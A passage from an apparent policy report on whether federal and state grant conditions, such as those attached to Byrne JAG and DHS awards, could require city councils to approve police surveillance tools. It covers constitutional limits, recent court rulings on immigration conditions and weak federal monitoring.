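More conditions come with the award itself. In July 2026 the police in Providence, Rhode Island, won $197,757 for patrol boats. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Enhancing Maritime Homeland Security Through Law Enforcement Vessel Acquisition* (2026) attached 61 conditions to the money. One encourages the police to ban texting while driving. Another requires a "mandatory wear" policy if the grant pays for body armor. The official who accepts the award accepts all 61 conditions under penalty of perjury.

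BJA can later ask for records or visit. If a recipient breaks a condition, BJA can withhold money, refuse to cover a cost, or suspend or end the grant, and the Justice Department can demand repayment. A false certificate can lead to prosecution. The conditions still apply when a state passes the money on, so they can bind a small police department that has never dealt with the federal government. For example, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *DCJS 2025 LOLE- JAG Special Conditions* (2025) repeats federal terms in the state's agreements with local recipients. Homeland security grants work the same way under the Department of Homeland Security's *FY 2025 DHS Standard Terms and Conditions* (2024).

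### What the Constitution allows

A federal agency needs authority from Congress to impose a grant condition, and the Constitution's Spending Clause limits Congress's own power to set conditions. A condition must be clear enough for recipients to know what they are agreeing to, and it must relate to the purpose of the grant. The threatened loss of funding also can't be so large that recipients have no real choice.

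In September 2025, federal judge William Smith of Rhode Island threw out DHS grant conditions that required states and cities to help with immigration enforcement. He ruled in *Illinois v. Federal Emergency Management Agency* that the conditions broke all three limits, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog. DHS had cited its broad security mission, but the grants paid for work such as disaster relief, fire safety and dam safety, which have little to do with immigration.

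If Congress required a council vote on surveillance tools bought with a grant, the condition would probably pass these tests. It would be easy to understand and directly related to what the money pays for, and a city that refused would lose only the money for that tool. The same condition would be much weaker legally if the Justice Department added it without a law authorizing it.

### Crump's proposal

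Crump (2021), in *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology*, asked the incoming Biden administration to support a law requiring local elected representatives to approve any federally funded surveillance technology through a public process. The law would also require a formal policy specifying when police may use the tool, how they will handle and secure its data, and how they will judge whether it works. If Congress didn't act, she wanted the administration to set up a pledge program in which leading police departments promised to do the same voluntarily.

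She argued for federal action because the country has some 18,000 law enforcement agencies and persuading cities one by one takes a long time. About 30 places have surveillance laws now, more than five years after she wrote. A condition on the local Byrne JAG awards alone would cover roughly 40 times that many recipients.

No version of her proposal seems to have become federal law. The closest rule is the older Byrne JAG requirement that applicants let their governing body review the application. It requires only review, so a council that dislikes the plan has no veto under the federal rule. The review also covers the whole application, in which a camera may be one line in the budget.

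BJA could, however, impose a stronger condition through a process it already uses. It withholds money until it receives a mayor's certificate, and it could withhold money for a surveillance tool until the city certified that its council had approved the tool and a use policy. The council would then vote after the award but before the city spent the money, avoiding the last-minute rush that Oakland's council faced. Providence's grant runs until September 2028, over two years after the award, which leaves plenty of time for a vote. Council members would still feel pressure to take money the city had already won, but police would not yet have signed with a vendor.

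Deciding whose approval to require is harder. In San Diego, a regional agency bought facial recognition for 25 departments, so a law would have to specify which jurisdictions' elected representatives get to vote. Some city charters leave such decisions to the mayor, and a federal rule requiring a council vote would interfere with how those cities govern themselves, even if its aim was local control.

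### Conditions on particular tools

The Justice Department has come closer to the other half of Crump's proposal, the use policy. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *BJA FY24 Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance (JAG) Program Federal Grant Conditions*, which Massachusetts published, barred spending on facial recognition "unless the recipient has policies and procedures in place" to protect privacy and civil rights. Recipients had to show the department these policies only if it asked.

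That condition is missing from the Providence award, which used money from the 2025 program year. BJA seems to have dropped the rule, though the comparison isn't perfect because the 2024 grant went to a state and the later one went to a city. None of Providence's 61 conditions mentions license plate readers either.

The rules on drones moved the other way. In 2024 recipients could not spend the money on drones, but now they can if BJA approves first and they assure it that they have sufficient policies on privacy, civil liberties and cybersecurity. Recipients must similarly certify their body camera policies, which cover subjects such as data storage and privacy, and BJA may withhold the money until they do. These rules are stronger than the old one on facial recognition because police have to act before they can spend. But the police department can write the policy itself, and the council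 doesn't have to see it.

Grant conditions that an administration creates can also disappear when it leaves office. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *BJA FY23 Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance (JAG) Program Federal Grant Conditions* required police to adopt specified controls before buying anything on a list of "controlled equipment". The rule came from a Biden executive order on policing, and the Office of Justice Programs, the bureau's parent office, listed it among its standard conditions that year. It is not in the Providence award, and it seems to be gone from the list the Office of Justice Programs (2026) published in May. The duty to let a governing body review the application has lasted because Congress wrote it into law.

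Congress has considered going further on facial recognition. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) suggested that lawmakers could require grant recipients to have their systems tested. The U.S. Congress' *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Representative Ted Lieu, would generally require police to get a court order before searching databases of identified photographs, such as driver's license pictures. A state or city that did not substantially comply would lose 15 percent of its Byrne JAG money. According to Congress.wiki's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025), the bill has made no progress since Lieu introduced it in July 2025.

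A 15 percent cut would cost Providence about $29,700. That is far from coercive, but a police department that valued facial recognition might accept the loss. The bill also gives judges the main decision, so even if it passed, a council might have no more say than it has now.

### Does anyone check?

To enforce a grant condition reliably, a funder needs to know what recipients buy, and the Justice Department has not always known. In April 2021, Representative Yvette Clarke, Senator Ron Wyden and other members of Congress asked the department about its funding of predictive policing. It took nearly a year to reply and left most of their questions unanswered, according to Clarke's office. The department told them that its Bureau of Justice Assistance "does not have specific records" confirming how many recipients had spent Byrne JAG money on predictive policing, Gizmodo reported.

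The lawmakers wrote to the department again in January 2024. They noted that the department had been making grants for predictive policing since at least 2009 (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2024). Federal law bars grant recipients from discriminating by race, and the department is supposed to check that they comply. Its reply to their earlier letter had not indicated that it had investigated any of the cities that used Byrne JAG money for such software. The lawmakers wanted the department to stop paying for these systems unless the systems met evidence standards (Nextgov, *Stop funding predictive policing tech without ‘evidence standards,’ lawmakers tell DOJ*, 2024).

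This evidence covers only one kind of software, and the lawmakers who gathered it were critics of it. But the admission came from the department itself, and it weakens the case for any plan that relies on federal monitoring. The department could evidently count some purchases when it wanted to, since it had published how many governments bought license plate readers with the same program's money in 2012.

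The reporting rules make gaps likely. A Byrne JAG recipient has to report grants it passes on only if they are worth $30,000 or more, and only the first time the money changes hands. A state could give a town $25,000 for plate readers without reporting it under that rule. A required council vote would be easier to check than most conditions because it would leave a public record. Residents, reporters and council members could notice if the vote had never happened, without waiting for BJA to visit.

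### When the condition overrides the council

Federal agencies have pursued conditions on immigration much more actively. BJA told applicants in the March 2026 notice that it would not fund any program that "impedes or hinders the enforcement of federal immigration law". It also encouraged them to spend the money on immigration partnerships, including 287(g) agreements, which New Orleans's mayor had banned a month earlier.

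Four of the conditions on Providence's boat grant also concern immigration. One bars the police from restricting what anyone in government tells DHS about a person's immigration status. It covers the "program or activity" that the grant supports, a phrase from civil rights law that covers all the operations of a department that gets federal money. The condition can therefore apply to officers who don't use the boats.

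This could conflict with a council's use policy. In Los Angeles, a federal grant paid for 60 plate readers, and the contract for them bans giving the data to ICE. Under the 2026 notice, BJA could argue that such a ban hinders immigration enforcement. A city that had limited its cameras might then be less likely to get the money than one that had not.

So far the courts have mostly sided with states and cities.

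| Ruling | Grants | What the government demanded | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DHS grants, including disaster relief | Help with immigration enforcement | States that sued |
| August 2026 | Transportation and housing | No promotion of "gender ideology" or "illegal immigration" | Dozens of local governments, for the most part |
| September 2026 | Homeland Security Grant Program | Changes to how elections are run | Cities and counties in Ohio, Texas and Tennessee |
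| November 2026 | Policing, criminal justice and juvenile justice | Help with immigration enforcement | More than 20 states |

In the first case, Smith also found that DHS had used an arbitrary process with too little reasoning (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Immigration Conditions on Disaster Funds Blocked by Judge*, 2025). In the August ruling, a divided appeals panel concluded that the agencies had probably exceeded their authority (Law360, *9th Circ. Panel Largely Upholds Block On Feds' Grant Terms*).

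The September 2026 case matters most for police technology because it involved the program that paid for Seattle's drone. In the complaint for their own lawsuit over the program, published by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, the states calculated that the election demands put at least $148 million of their 2026 money at risk. Judge Amir Ali ruled for the cities and counties because Congress created the grants to deal with terrorism and did not authorize FEMA to use them for election reform, according to *Trump can’t hold terror funds ‘hostage’ to coerce election reforms* (Klasfeld, 2026).

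The November ruling covers money for police equipment and crime prevention (Knapp, 2026, *Federal judge blocks Trump administration from tying police grants to immigration enforcement*). It was Connecticut's second such win in two years (CT Capitol Dispatch, 2026, *Connecticut Blocks Immigration Conditions on Law Enforcement Funds*). The ruling may well cover conditions like Providence's, which BJA wrote to apply only where no court ruling blocks them.

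Five days after Smith ruled for the states in 2025, DHS cut grant allocations, and the states sued again. They alleged that DHS's only explanation was that it had adjusted the awards "per DHS directive", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Smith later granted a motion to enforce his ruling, but in October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia told the Rhode Island court that DHS was still tying grants to help with immigration enforcement (Law360's *States Say DHS Tying Grants To Immigration Agenda, Again*). Smith's order protects only the states that sued, so a city elsewhere may still have to choose between keeping its policy and getting the grant.

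Cities that distrust the current administration need not oppose every strong grant condition. The courts objected to agencies that invented conditions or stretched a grant's purpose, and a law requiring local approval of the tools a grant buys would do neither. But the episode is a good reason to write the rule into a narrowly worded statute and let the council decide what the use policy says. If federal officials could judge whether a policy was good enough, they could reject one for protecting immigrants' data.

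### States as funders

States have less need for grant conditions because they can usually pass laws that bind their cities directly. Illinois did this when it restricted the use of license plate data for immigration enforcement. Louisiana has used the same power to make its cities cooperate with immigration authorities, so state control doesn't always favor city councils.

Grant conditions could still help in states that can't pass a surveillance law. The Washington State authority that funds license plate readers to fight car theft could require a council resolution naming the product and its yearly cost before paying. This would have changed little in Everett, where the council voted anyway, but it would force a vote when a department had applied without telling the council.

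States also choose who gets much of the federal money. In Pennsylvania, staff and advisory committees review each proposed Byrne JAG award, and a state commission considers it at a public quarterly meeting, according to the Pennsylvania Commission on Crime and Delinquency. A resident could learn at the meeting about a tool that the local council had never discussed, but the council would have no vote unless the commission asked for one.

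### Why gifts and free trials escape

Most conditions apply to what the grant buys. No federal money paid for the five months when Flock kept Denver's cameras running for free, so a federal rule on buying plate readers would not have applied. Federal grant conditions would also not have covered the Los Angeles foundation's share of the drones, Project NOLA's alerts or the free Clearview accounts. A strict rule on grants alone might push police toward donors and vendors, who ask for less paperwork.

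A condition can reach further if it covers how a department behaves instead of what it buys. Under Lieu's bill, police who broke the facial recognition rules would put their city's grant at risk even if the software had been free. Congress could write a similar rule for council approval, requiring any department that takes Byrne JAG money to get a vote on every new surveillance tool, whoever paid for it, including gifts and trials. Such a rule would be easier to challenge, because a city could argue that a donated camera has nothing to do with a grant for boats. It also wouldn't stop a department with no federal grant from accepting any tool it liked.

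Private donors could set the same condition without a new law. A police foundation, for example, could withhold money until the council had approved the tool and its use policy. But police often go to a foundation because it is faster than going to the council, so a foundation that required a vote would be much less useful to them.
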